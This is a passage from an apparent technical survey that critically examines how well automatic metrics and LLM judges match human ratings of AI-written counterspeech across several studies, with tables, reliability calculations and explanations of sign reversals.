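ROUGE and BERTScore correlate somewhat with expert ratings of coherence. BERTScore's Kendall correlation with coherence is 0.26, so, ignoring ties, it orders about 63% of pairs of replies the same way the experts do, compared with 50% by chance. Its correlation with relevance is 0.17, or about 59% of pairs.

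The experts saw the reference reply beside the one they were scoring. This probably led them to give higher scores to replies that resembled the reference, which would favour the overlap metrics. The weak results are therefore stronger evidence against those metrics.

BLEU-4's correlation with the human ratings has the wrong sign for all four qualities. Its correlations match those of BLEU-3 to three decimal places, which suggests that few replies shared even three consecutive words with a reference and that both scores were at or near zero for most replies. The replies that did may often have been stock phrases from the three smaller models.

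Hengle and colleagues also average the four correlations for each metric, but their method is unfair to the overlap metrics. Aggressiveness is a fault, so a good overlap metric should correlate negatively with it, but the average counts a negative value against the metric. Reversing that sign raises the average from 0.19 to 0.22 for BERTScore and from 0.14 to 0.25 for ROUGE-2. ROUGE-2 then beats BERTScore, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that BERTScore is more reliable. Both still score well below GPT-4, which averages 0.58.

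### Why pooling systems can reverse the sign

The results look worse for the metrics in a smaller study, *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (Jones, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 180 replies to hateful messages, apparently 60 from each of three models. They used ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, without extra training. The third model was DialoGPT, a small model that Microsoft built for conversation, which they trained further on 4,003 examples from Multi-Target CONAN, a counterspeech dataset. The references came from the same dataset.

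Thirteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated the replies from one to five stars for specificity, opposition, relatedness, lack of toxicity and fluency. They did not rate persuasiveness and were told to disregard it when rating opposition, so a reply that flatly contradicts the message could get five stars for opposition even if it would convince nobody.

The Pearson correlation with the average of the five scores was −0.05 for ROUGE-L and −0.10 for BERTScore. The results differ when each of the three models is analyzed separately.

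| Replies from | Average rating | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Vicuna as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 3.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna | 4.43 | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 4.62 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| All three | 4.03 | 0.87 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.82 |

BERTScore has a positive correlation with the ratings within each model and a negative one over all 180 replies. This is possible because the top line of the formula for Pearson's $r$ splits into two parts:

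$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})=\underbrace{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\bar{x}_k)(y_i-\bar{y}_k)}_{\text{within each model }k}+\underbrace{\sum_k n_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})}_{\text{between models}}$$

The first part is positive because all three correlations within models are positive. The total is negative, so the second part must be negative and large enough to outweigh the first. This means the models that people rated higher had lower BERTScores on average. The likely reason is that DialoGPT, which produced by far the worst text, was trained on the dataset that supplied the references, so its text was most like them.

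Jones and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics may work for models trained on the same kind of data as the references. The evidence for this is weak, because with 60 replies, the 95% confidence interval for DialoGPT's BERTScore correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.52.

Pooling the models' outputs inflates the correlations of other metrics too. When Vicuna scored each quality separately, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the crowd's, the highest in the study, but the correlation within each model was between 0.30 and 0.43. Much of the 0.82 therefore reflects the easy distinction between DialoGPT and two much better models.

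BARTScore uses a language model called BART to estimate how probable one text is given another. Its "recall" version, the probability of the reference given the reply, also had a higher correlation with human ratings overall (0.58) than within each of the three models (0.23, 0.44 and 0.16). It was the best of the nine versions the researchers tried. The "precision" version, the probability of the reply given the reference, had a correlation of −0.61. A researcher who had to choose a version in advance could have picked either.

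Length may explain part of this contrast. The researchers let ChatGPT and Vicuna write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Vicuna replies they quote are numbered lists of several points, while the DialoGPT replies are single sentences. A longer reply tends to include more of the reference's content, which raises recall, but also more content that isn't in the reference, which lowers precision. If raters also liked the fuller replies, recall would correlate with their scores mostly because both rise with length.

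### When better replies get lower scores

Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, tested whether evidence improves counterspeech. Their program searches 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union and gives a language model summaries of the three most relevant passages. They had four models write replies, each with and without the evidence.

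For the human evaluation, 26 volunteers read ten hateful messages with nine replies to each: one from Multi-Target CONAN, four written without evidence and four with it. They scored all 90 replies from 1 to 3 on relevance, factuality, cogency (how sound the arguments are) and correctness (grammar and politeness). They also marked whether each reply was effective, meaning persuasive and likely to change someone's view, and picked the best reply to each message.

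The researchers averaged the 26 ratings of each reply and computed Spearman correlations with four metrics, which gives these values for all systems together:

| Metric | Relevance | Factuality | Cogency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.05 |

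The largest correlation in the study, 0.36, was between BLEU and correctness among the replies written without evidence (p = 0.008). BLEU also correlated negatively with factuality (p = 0.014). Neither correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

This does not show that the true correlations are zero. With 90 replies and a correction for 16 tests, a study would reliably detect only correlations of nearly 0.4 or more. All but one of Hengle and colleagues' correlations for ROUGE and BERTScore are below 0.36, so a study of this size would usually miss them. The 90 replies also answered only ten messages, so the effective sample is smaller than 90.

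The raters may have confused factuality with cogency, because the instructions appear to swap the descriptions of their levels. The top level of factuality describes sound arguments, and the top level of cogency describes correct information, though the example replies under each heading match its name. Raters who followed the descriptions would have scored each quality under the other's name.

Damo and colleagues do not report a correlation between the metrics and the effectiveness ratings, the study's closest measure of perceived persuasiveness, but their averages for each system allow a rough comparison. METEOR and BERTScore are given here out of 100.

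| System | METEOR | BERTScore | Marked effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 16.4 | 85.8 | 66% |
| Llama with evidence | 17.4 | 85.1 | 76% |
| Command R | 14.3 | 85.9 | 46% |
| Command R with evidence | 16.0 | 85.2 | 66% |
| Mistral | 14.4 | 85.8 | 42% |
| Mistral with evidence | 15.1 | 85.4 | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 85.8 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini with evidence | 16.6 | 85.4 | 73% |

Adding evidence made volunteers rate all four models as more effective, but it lowered BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L for every model. A developer who relied on any of these three metrics would have removed a feature that people liked. The scores probably fell because the references contain few facts, so adding facts makes a reply less like them.

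Across the eight systems, the Spearman correlation between BERTScore and the share of "effective" marks is about −0.77. For METEOR it is 0.95, although the correlations on single replies are all 0.14 or lower. METEOR gives more weight to recall than to precision, so longer or fuller replies may score higher, as with BARTScore in the study by Jones and colleagues.

This evidence is too weak to justify adopting METEOR. It covers only eight systems, which are four models in two versions each. The metric averages come from 5,003 messages, but the human ratings come from only ten. With several metrics compared, one may well match the ratings by chance.

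### Counter-arguments and persuasiveness

The study nearest to ordinary debate is *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, by Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025). They made 150 pairs of argument and counter-argument, each three sentences long, from Change My View posts and replies that Hua and colleagues gathered in 2019. Two models, Command R+ and the much smaller Mistral 7B, then wrote their own counter-arguments, with and without evidence from a web search.

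Crowd workers scored a sample of 75 counter-arguments from 1 to 3 on opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness. The researchers kept the four workers who passed their test questions, added up the five scores and compared the totals with the automatic metrics. They describe the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore as poor. The best of three language-model judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the human scores.

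| System | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 20.35 | 18.36 | 86.38 |
| Command R+ with web evidence | 20.80 | 18.67 | 86.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.36 | 15.93 | 86.23 |
| Mistral 7B with web evidence | 17.30 | 16.58 | 86.29 |

The crowd workers ranked the two systems with web evidence highest. One of these systems ranks first on BLEU and the other last. On BERTScore, one ranks second and the other last, and the scores of all four systems span 0.23 points on a 0–100 scale.

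The gap between the systems' average BERTScores is too small to be meaningful. In the study by Damo and colleagues, an average BERTScore over 5,003 replies had a margin of error of about 0.04 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so for 150 replies of similar variability it would be about 0.23 points, as large as the whole spread between the four systems.

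The two studies also show that an unadjusted BERTScore is not very informative by itself. One used replies to hate speech and the other used counter-arguments on everyday controversies, with different models and references, yet every system in both scored between 85 and 87. Their BLEU scores were about 1 and about 20 out of 100. Some of that difference may come from the settings or the comparison text. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe BLEU and ROUGE as overlap with the reference in one passage, and with the claim that the counter-argument attacks in another.

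These crowd workers scored persuasiveness, but only as one-fifth of a total. So none of the studies above reports a correlation between an overlap metric and persuasiveness alone on individual replies. Jones and colleagues excluded persuasiveness, Hengle and colleagues did not ask about it, and Damo and colleagues collected ratings of it but left them out of their analysis. Cima and colleagues asked about persuasiveness in a larger crowd experiment and found negative correlations.

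### References that people rate poorly

Comparing replies with a reference makes sense only if the reference is good. In 2019, Hua and colleagues' judges usually ranked the human-written reply first, but in three of the recent datasets people thought the references were poor.

The crowd workers who rated the 75 counter-arguments ranked the reference below all four systems, and so did the three language-model judges. This ranking doesn't fully reflect the quality of human writing, because the references were shortened from Reddit replies that averaged about 30 sentences. Yeginbergen and colleagues had a Llama model summarise the replies and then edited the summaries by hand to three sentences, which may have removed some of what made the replies convincing.

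The volunteers in the study by Damo and colleagues also put the reference last on every quality.

| Reply | Relevance | Factuality | Cogency | Correctness | Marked effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from the dataset | 2.07 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 2.28 | 18% |
| Lowest score for any model | 2.58 | 1.77 | 2.11 | 2.69 | 42% |

They chose the reference as the best of the nine replies 7 times out of 260, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The researchers warn against concluding that language models write better counterspeech than people, since the dataset's writers worked under different conditions and did not follow the same instructions.

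Hengle and colleagues' paper describes only the rating of model-written replies, but Alali and colleagues found that the data they released also contain expert scores for about 1,400 of the human-written references. On coherence, 95% of references scored 1 or 2 out of 5 (612 and 712 of 1,397), and none scored 5. On relevance, 80% scored 1 or 2. On suitableness, half got the lowest mark and 11% got the highest.

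The definition of coherence partly explains these results. It requires specific, evidence-based arguments, but the dataset gives each message several replies with different aims, such as asking a question, denouncing the message or saying something positive. A good question contains no evidence, so it would deserve a low mark for coherence. The definition cannot explain the low marks for relevance, or why the experts thought half of the references were unsuitable to post.

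Weak references can add noise to a metric and also bias it against better replies. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5 and the reference is a 3. A metric that measures closeness to the reference gives its highest score to replies of quality 3 and lower scores to both better and worse replies.

- If the systems write replies of quality 1 to 3, the closest replies are also the best ones, and the correlation is positive.
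- If they write replies of quality 3 to 5, the closest replies are the worst ones, and the correlation is negative.
- If the replies cover the whole range evenly, the correlation is about zero, even though the metric measures closeness perfectly.

This explanation is simplified, because replies can differ from a reference in ways unrelated to quality, but it fits many of the findings. DialoGPT wrote poor replies, and its overlap scores correlated positively with human ratings. Giving four stronger models evidence from official documents improved their replies but lowered their overlap scores. The explanation also suggests that the mismatch between scores and ratings will grow as models improve, unless the references improve too.

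Studies of summarisation give some evidence that overlap scores match human ratings better when the reference texts are better. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, which reviews the history of these comparisons, cites a 2024 study of GPT-3 summaries by Zhang and others. When the researchers replaced the standard references with summaries by freelance writers, ROUGE-L matched human ratings of faithfulness more closely. The review also cites Moramarco and others, who found in 2022 that results for medical notes changed with the reference text.

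### What else can distort a correlation

A correlation shrinks when the texts span a narrow range of quality, even if the metric works just as well. If a metric's score equals the human rating times a constant, plus random error, and the correlation is 0.5, the ratings account for a quarter of the variation in the metric and error accounts for the other three-quarters.

Now take only replies that vary as little as ChatGPT's did in the study by Jones and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.87 for all the replies. The part due to the ratings shrinks to $(0.32/0.87)^2$, or 0.135 of its former size, and the error stays the same:

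$$r=\sqrt{\frac{0.135}{0.135+3}}\approx 0.21$$

The metric's correlation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.21, although the metric is no worse. The researchers therefore call the correlations for ChatGPT's replies uninformative. The effect matters for any study that compares only current models, because most of their replies are good.

A narrow range cannot explain the near-zero correlations over all three models, where the ratings varied widely. Nor can it produce a negative sign.

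Older summarisation research shows the same difficulty with good texts. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric*, Novikova and others found in 2017 that word-overlap metrics could identify bad systems but were poor at separating medium from good ones, and Peyrard found in 2019 that different versions of ROUGE were less consistent with one another on highly rated summaries. Studies also disagreed about which version was best. In 2013 Rankel and others found that ROUGE-1 was the weakest on news summaries, but in 2017 Peyrard and others found that it was the strongest on different data.

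Unreliable ratings also pull a correlation towards zero, but they explain little of the weak correlation in these studies. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the crowd workers' alpha for the overall score was 0.66, and three workers rated each reply. If 0.66 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of 0.85. The highest correlation any metric could then reach is about 0.92. Correcting for noise would change BERTScore's correlation from −0.10 to −0.11.

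Rater noise is an even weaker excuse in the study by Damo and colleagues, which had 26 volunteers. Even if a single volunteer's ratings had a reliability of just 0.1, the average of 26 would have a reliability of 0.74, and a metric could correlate with that average at up to 0.86. Noise would matter much more in a study with two or three raters who hardly agree.

**A single reference.** In *CrowdCounter*, Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of how much it matters whether a system takes the same approach as the reference writer. They asked crowd workers to write six kinds of reply to hateful messages: empathy, humour, questioning, shaming, warning of consequences and pointing out contradictions. They then trained four models on these replies in two versions. In one, the models saw only the hateful message. In the other, the prompt also named the kind of reply to write, and the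 researchers compared the result with a reference of that kind.

They compared the replies with reference replies using BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. Telling the model which kind of reply to write raised the BLEURT score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and kind. Better replies may explain some of the gain, but not all of it. When Meta's Llama 3 was told to ask a question, its BLEURT score rose by 4%, but an automatic measure of toxicity also rose by 88% and one of argument quality fell by 23%.

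Choosing only texts with extreme metric scores can make a correlation look stronger than it is. For each kind of reply, Saha and colleagues selected the ten with the highest BLEURT scores and the ten with the lowest, and four experts gave each reply a single score from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlations between BLEURT and the experts' ratings were 0.71 for shaming, 0.66 for contradiction, 0.37 for warning, 0.31 for empathy, 0.18 for humour and 0.17 for questions. Saha and colleagues take these results as support for the metric.

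Leaving out the middle widens the range of the metric, which has the opposite effect to a narrow range of ratings. If the chosen replies lie about two standard deviations above or below the average score, the variance of the metric is four times as large as in the full set. A correlation of 0.30 over all replies would then appear as about 0.53:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{4\times0.09}{4\times0.09+0.91}}\approx 0.53$$

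Twenty replies of each kind is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.57 for questions and from about 0.39 to 0.88 for shaming, so the difference between the two may be partly chance. The study shows that BLEURT can tell some very good replies from some very bad ones, but it gives much less evidence of how well BLEURT would rank two ordinary replies, which is what a developer usually needs.

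## A large crowd experiment on replies to toxic messages

Most of the studies above relied on a few dozen raters at most. In *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2025), Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues had nearly 4,800 crowd workers rate replies to toxic comments. The workers ranked the systems in a very different order than the automatic scores did. In July 2026, Cima and colleagues published a longer analysis of the same experiment, which includes versions of the automatic scores based on BLEU and BERTScore, agreement between raters, and a closer look at the replies people disliked.

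### Thirty-six versions of one model

The researchers tested whether counterspeech is more persuasive when the model writing it has information about the person and the conversation it is answering. They told Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, to write a brief, respectful reply as a forum moderator.

They varied the prompt and the training. The prompt could also contain up to two earlier messages from the conversation, ten earlier comments by the person who wrote the toxic message, or a summary of that person's interests and style. They fine-tuned some versions, training them further on a smaller set of examples. These were 500 pairs of hateful messages and replies from Multi-Target CONAN, 2,974 Reddit comments with replies that people had written to intervene, and about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from political forums on Reddit. Combining these options gave 36 versions.

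The 128 toxic comments came from five Reddit forums on American politics, two-thirds of them from one forum. A program that scores toxicity selected them. Many are obscene or insulting rather than hateful. One reads: "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha."

People rated seven versions. Six were chosen using automatic scores, and the seventh was the unmodified model, which served as the baseline. In the table, adapted versions used the forum or the conversation, personalised versions used the author's history, and some versions did both.

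| Fine-tuned on | Added to the prompt | Place in the automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Baseline |
| Nothing | Conversation | Worst adapted version |
| Nothing | Conversation, author's comments | Worst version with both |
| CONAN, political forums | Nothing | Best adapted version |
| Interventions | Author's comments | Worst personalised version |
| CONAN, interventions | Author's comments | Best personalised version |
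| CONAN, political forums | Conversation, author's comments | Best version with both |

### What the automatic scores stood for

Cima and colleagues used ROUGE as a stand-in for four qualities, comparing replies with a different text for each. None of these texts was a reference answer, whereas the studies in the previous section mostly used overlap scores to measure how closely a reply resembled one. Cima and colleagues also used three scores that do not measure overlap. The last two columns below are plain averages of the published scores for the seven versions.

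| Quality | How they scored it | 3 versions without fine-tuning | 4 fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | ROUGE with the toxic message | 0.126 | 0.135 |
| Diversity | 1 minus ROUGE between the version's own replies | 0.582 | 0.807 |
| Adaptation | 1 minus ROUGE with the baseline's replies | 0.549 (baseline excluded) | 0.888 |
| Personalisation, words | ROUGE with the author's earlier comments | 0.145 | 0.134 |
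| Personalisation, style | Correlation of grammatical features with the author's comments | 0.526 | 0.499 |
| Readability | Formula based on sentence and word length | 0.563 | 0.891 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Google's Perspective program | 0.051 | 0.155 |

They ranked all 36 versions on each of the seven scores, then searched for the order that differed least, in total, from those seven rankings. For the 2026 paper, they recalculated the four ROUGE scores once with BLEU and once with BERTScore, which gave two more combined rankings. The other three scores do not depend on which overlap metric is used, so the "BERTScore-based" ranking is only partly a test of BERTScore.

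On diversity, adaptation and readability, every fine-tuned version scored higher than every version without fine-tuning. However, the readability and adaptation scores are poor measures of a reply's quality. The readability formula favours short words and short sentences, so "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'", which one fine-tuned version wrote, would score well. Any reply that differs from the baseline's gets a high adaptation score, whether it suits the forum or makes no sense.

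Diversity is more reasonable to measure. The versions without fine-tuning repeated themselves a lot, and 90% of their replies contained a stock moderation phrase. Regular visitors to a forum would probably notice the repetition. But each crowd worker read only 14 replies, about two from each version, so their ratings could hardly reflect it. The diversity score may therefore reflect a real fault that ratings of single replies don't.

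### What the crowd workers judged

The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, each paid $0.70. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic message and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the author's habits. These numbers exclude people who finished too fast, failed a control question or gave the same answer throughout. The raters scored each reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on six statements.

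| Quality | The response … |
|---|---|
| Relevance | "is relevant to the toxic post" |
| Adequacy | "is suitable as counterspeech" |
| Truthfulness | "is truthful (i.e., honest, sincere)" |
| Persuasiveness, author | "would persuade the author of the toxic post" to rejoin the conversation and be civil |
| Persuasiveness, conversation | "would steer the overall conversation back to civil discourse" |
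| Artificiality | "was generated by AI" |

The group that saw the context also judged whether the reply was personalised or generic.

The two statements on persuasiveness follow *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024). In that paper, Hong, Blanco and colleagues tried to make models write replies that would keep the conversation civil and lead a hateful user to return without being hateful.

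In both groups, the four fine-tuned versions scored significantly lower than the baseline on nearly every measure except artificiality. People thought several of them sounded more human, but also less relevant, adequate, truthful and persuasive.

Adding information to the prompt helped only a little. Among raters who did not see the context, the version given both the conversation and the author's comments scored significantly higher than the baseline on adequacy and on persuading the author. Cima and colleagues found that it also beat the baseline on both persuasiveness statements among people who used social media "very often". Among raters who saw the context, however, they report a significant gain on persuading the author for a different version, which was given only the conversation. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that fine-tuning did harm than that any particular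 kind of added information helps.

Persuasiveness ratings also varied with the emotion a program detected in the reply. Replies that mainly expressed trust or anticipation scored highest, and angry ones scored significantly lower than the others. But there were only 140 replies, so the angry ones may have come mostly from versions that people disliked for other reasons.

### How the rankings compare

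For each group of raters, Cima and colleagues combined the ratings on all the statements into one ranking of the seven versions, then compared it with the automatic rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Seven versions form 21 pairs, so, assuming no ties, each $\tau$ can be converted into the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders. The last column gives the probability that two unrelated rankings would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction.

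| Rankings compared | $\tau$ | Same order : opposite order | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without context, people with context | 0.62 | 17 : 4 | 7% |
| ROUGE-based, people without context | −0.05 | 10 : 11 | 100% |
| ROUGE-based, people with context | −0.43 | 6 : 15 | 24% |
| BERTScore-based, people with context | −0.71 | 3 : 18 | 3% |

The two groups of people largely agreed. The ROUGE-based ranking was unrelated to one group's ranking and tended to run opposite to the other's, though chance could easily produce a split of 6 to 15. Only the BERTScore-based ranking had a clearly negative correlation, and that result is the most extreme of several comparisons.

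Two of the six or seven statements behind each human ranking concern persuasiveness, so these correlations reflect other qualities too. They also compare whole versions, not individual replies.

Cima and colleagues suggest that correlations this strong, even with the wrong sign, might help in building models that predict human judgements. Simply reversing the ranking would be a poor way to do that, because it would reward repetitive, hard-to-read text and would stop working as soon as the systems under test differed in some other way.

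### Near-zero agreement beside a stable ranking

The 17 to 4 agreement between the two groups is surprising because individual raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004 over the seven statements, with 0.005 for adequacy, 0.003 for steering the conversation and 0.002 for persuading the author. Two people rating the same reply gave it the same score about 29% of the time, which is roughly what chance would produce when most answers lie in the middle and upper part of the scale.

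The number of ratings explains most of the puzzle. In the group without context, 2,444 people each rated 14 of the 140 replies, which comes to about 244 ratings per reply. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of averages based on that many ratings:

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 raters | Average of 244 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.42 |
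| 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.55 |

This calculation is rough because it treats alpha as the reliability of a single rater and because rounding matters for such small values. A published 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, which would put the reliability of the average between 0.27 and 0.38.

Even so, a panel of three, the usual size, would have produced almost pure noise about individual replies, while 244 people produce a moderately reliable average. The ranking of versions is more reliable still, because each version's average combines 20 replies and nearly 4,900 ratings. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing the reliability of both single ratings and averages, since the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that researchers use.

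A ranking can be stable even when the differences are small. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, an alpha of 0.005 would mean that the replies' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.07 points, since $\sqrt{0.005}\approx 0.07$. Cima and colleagues planned for about 2,500 people per group to detect differences of a fifth of a standard deviation. When the same people rate both versions, a sample of that size can detect differences about a third as large, so a significant result here may reflect a gap that few readers would notice.

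Similarity between the texts is a weak explanation for the low alpha, because the replies ranged from polite paragraphs to incoherent one-liners. Some raters were probably careless, and the exclusion rules would have caught only the obvious cases. Raters also differed consistently from one another. Older raters tended to give lower scores, and age accounts for about 4% of the variation in the average persuasiveness score each rater gave (correlations of −0.19 and −0.20).

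The alpha of 0.004 could mean that the effect of counterspeech depends on the reader's expectations and background, as Cima and colleagues suggest, but it is equally consistent with raters clicking at random.

### What was wrong with the fine-tuned replies

To find out why people disliked the fine-tuned versions, the researchers checked all 128 replies from each version for three faults. They counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They classed it as degenerate if it was shorter than ten tokens, broke off early, or copied eight or more words in a row from the toxic message. They classed it as "unframed" if it had no sign of moderation, such as an appeal to a rule or a request addressed to the author.

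| Fine-tuned on | Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Toxic | Degenerate | Unframed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 56 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Nothing | Conversation | 59 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | Conversation, author's comments | 74 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| CONAN, political forums | Nothing | 19 | 13% | 27% | 80% |
| Interventions | Author's comments | 12 | 5% | 27% | 36% |
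| CONAN, interventions | Author's comments | 14 | 3% | 20% | 66% |
| CONAN, political forums | Conversation, author's comments | 17 | 9% | 41% | 91% |

The later analysis contradicts what Cima and colleagues suspected in 2025, that the model could not handle so many instructions and pieces of information at once. Two of the seven versions had the same information in the prompt, the conversation and the author's comments, but only one was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version wrote an unframed reply to 116 of the 128 messages, and the other never did.

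They also considered whether the model was copying rude language from its training data and from the author's comments. The data support this only in part. About 19% of the training exchanges from political forums were above the toxicity threshold, compared with 5% of the CONAN pairs and 1% of the interventions, and training on the forums multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. But among the versions trained on the forums, those that had the author's comments in the prompt gave fewer toxic replies (7.6% against 9.9%).

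Their preferred explanation is that fine-tuning changed the kind of text the model wrote. Replies in CONAN argue against a hateful message without addressing its author, and ordinary Reddit replies just continue the conversation. Training on CONAN alone raised the share of unframed replies from 0% to 83%. Across all versions, replies averaged 5.6 sentences without fine-tuning and 1.4 with it, and the share that appealed to a norm of behaviour fell from 96% to 20%. One fine-tuned version answered a complaint about forgiving political opponents with "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful."

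On this account, the crowd workers gave higher ratings to replies they could recognise as moderation, even though they thought those replies were more likely to come from a machine. Unframed replies did score lower on adequacy. In a random pair of one framed and one unframed reply, the unframed one would score lower about 72% of the time, ignoring ties.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from differences between versions. Across the seven versions, the use of imperatives ("please refrain", "let's focus") had a rank correlation of 0.93 with average adequacy. Within each version, the correlation between such features and the ratings was always below 0.20. So the account may explain why people preferred some versions, but not why they preferred one reply to another from the same version.

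Length could also explain the ratings. The three versions that people liked wrote replies three to six times as long as the other four. Their replies were also polite, used complete sentences and rarely contained nonsense. These features changed together, so seven averages cannot show which of them mattered. Having new people rate the moderator-style replies after cutting them to 17 tokens would test the effect of length directly.

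The instructions may also have influenced the result. They defined counterspeech as a response meant "to encourage a more respectful and constructive communication", which fits a moderator's appeal better than a sharp rebuttal. Raters looking for the stronger argument might have judged the CONAN style more favorably.

### How far the result extends

The negative correlations depend heavily on the contrast between fine-tuned versions and the others, which accounts for 12 of the 21 pairs of versions. Three of the automatic scores were much higher for the fine-tuned versions, but people strongly disliked them. These 12 pairs therefore all tend to be discordant for the same reason, which makes them closer to one observation than to 12.

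The sample also overrepresents extremes, because it includes the best and worst versions according to the ROUGE-based ranking. This can make a correlation, positive or negative, look stronger. People never rated the other 29 versions, and some of them might have done better than any of the seven they did rate.

Choosing the 20 replies with the most typical scores removed every reply above the toxicity threshold, although between 3% and 13% of the fine-tuned versions' full output was above it. The crowd workers therefore saw a less toxic sample than a real forum would have, and fine-tuning is probably more harmful than their ratings suggest.

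Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning helped. Two graduate assistants judged 50 replies from each of three methods, all based on a smaller version of Llama 2. They considered 80% of the fine-tuned model's replies effective, against 72% for a model trained with automatic rewards for civil outcomes and 54% for a model that only had instructions. The fine-tuned replies were less relevant, at 68% against 88% for instructions alone. The model with only instructions often wrote essays, letters or imaginary conversations between several users, which do not suit social media. In the experiment by Cima and colleagues, the unmodified model wrote short, usable messages, so fine-tuning had less to correct.

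Hong and colleagues did use reference answers, and BERTScore ranked the three methods in the same order as the ratings of effectiveness (0.85, 0.83 and 0.82). A random order would match one time in six, so this is weak evidence for BERTScore. Still, it suggests that the negative correlations in the larger experiment came partly from the stand-ins and the choice of systems, and may not apply to overlap metrics in general.

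Another limit is that Llama-2-13B is far behind current models, which would be much less likely to need fine-tuning for this task or to answer a toxic comment with nonsense. Cima and colleagues repeated the automatic part of the study with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and all seven scores changed significantly, some for the better and some for the worse. They did not collect human ratings of its replies, so nobody knows whether the scores would still fail to match people's judgements.

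The crowd workers were guessing how the author of a toxic comment would react to the replies, which no author saw. A field experiment suggests that such guesses may be wrong. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) randomly assigned 2,664 Twitter/X users who had posted hateful content to receive different replies or none. Replies that a language model had tailored to the post were ineffective and may have backfired, while generic warnings about the consequences of such posts reduced hate speech.

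## Whether language-model judges match raters better

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. The prompt normally contains the message, the reply, a definition of the quality being judged and a scale. The model returns a score or picks the better of two replies. Unlike metrics that count shared words, it needs no reference text.

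*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), which tests counterspeech in several languages, gives a typical prompt. The prompt instructs the model to evaluate only the reply, using the hateful message as context, and includes the lines "You MUST use the full scale (1–5). Avoid defaulting to high scores."

In principle, a language-model judge could avoid both faults that the bike-lane replies showed in the overlap metrics. A model that can interpret the sentence should detect that "bike lanes raise traffic deaths" argues for the wrong side, and it can give full marks to a good argument about trade that no reference writer thought of. Researchers can also ask it directly about persuasiveness and describe the audience. But no formula shows the judge's standards, so researchers have to compare its scores with people's.

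### A tournament of counterspeech systems

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, used JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, to rank nine sets of replies. Eight came from four small open models, each tested as released and after fine-tuning on counterspeech. The ninth consisted of expert-written or expert-edited reference replies from two datasets.

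JudgeLM compared every pair of systems on each hateful message by scoring both replies. The system with the higher score got a point, and each got half a point for a tie. Three people judged 720 pairings, covering 20 messages. Where all three judged the same pairings, their average kappa was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. The table gives each system's share of the points as a percentage.

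| Replies from | People | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 18.02 | 20.20 |
| Reference writers | 17.60 | 8.98 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 14.80 | 16.09 |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 11.59 | 13.30 |
| Mistral (base model) | 10.75 | 9.05 |
| Mistral (base model), fine-tuned | 9.08 | 8.70 |
| Mistral-Instruct, fine-tuned | 7.54 | 8.50 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7.26 | 11.07 |
| Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned | 3.35 | 4.11 |

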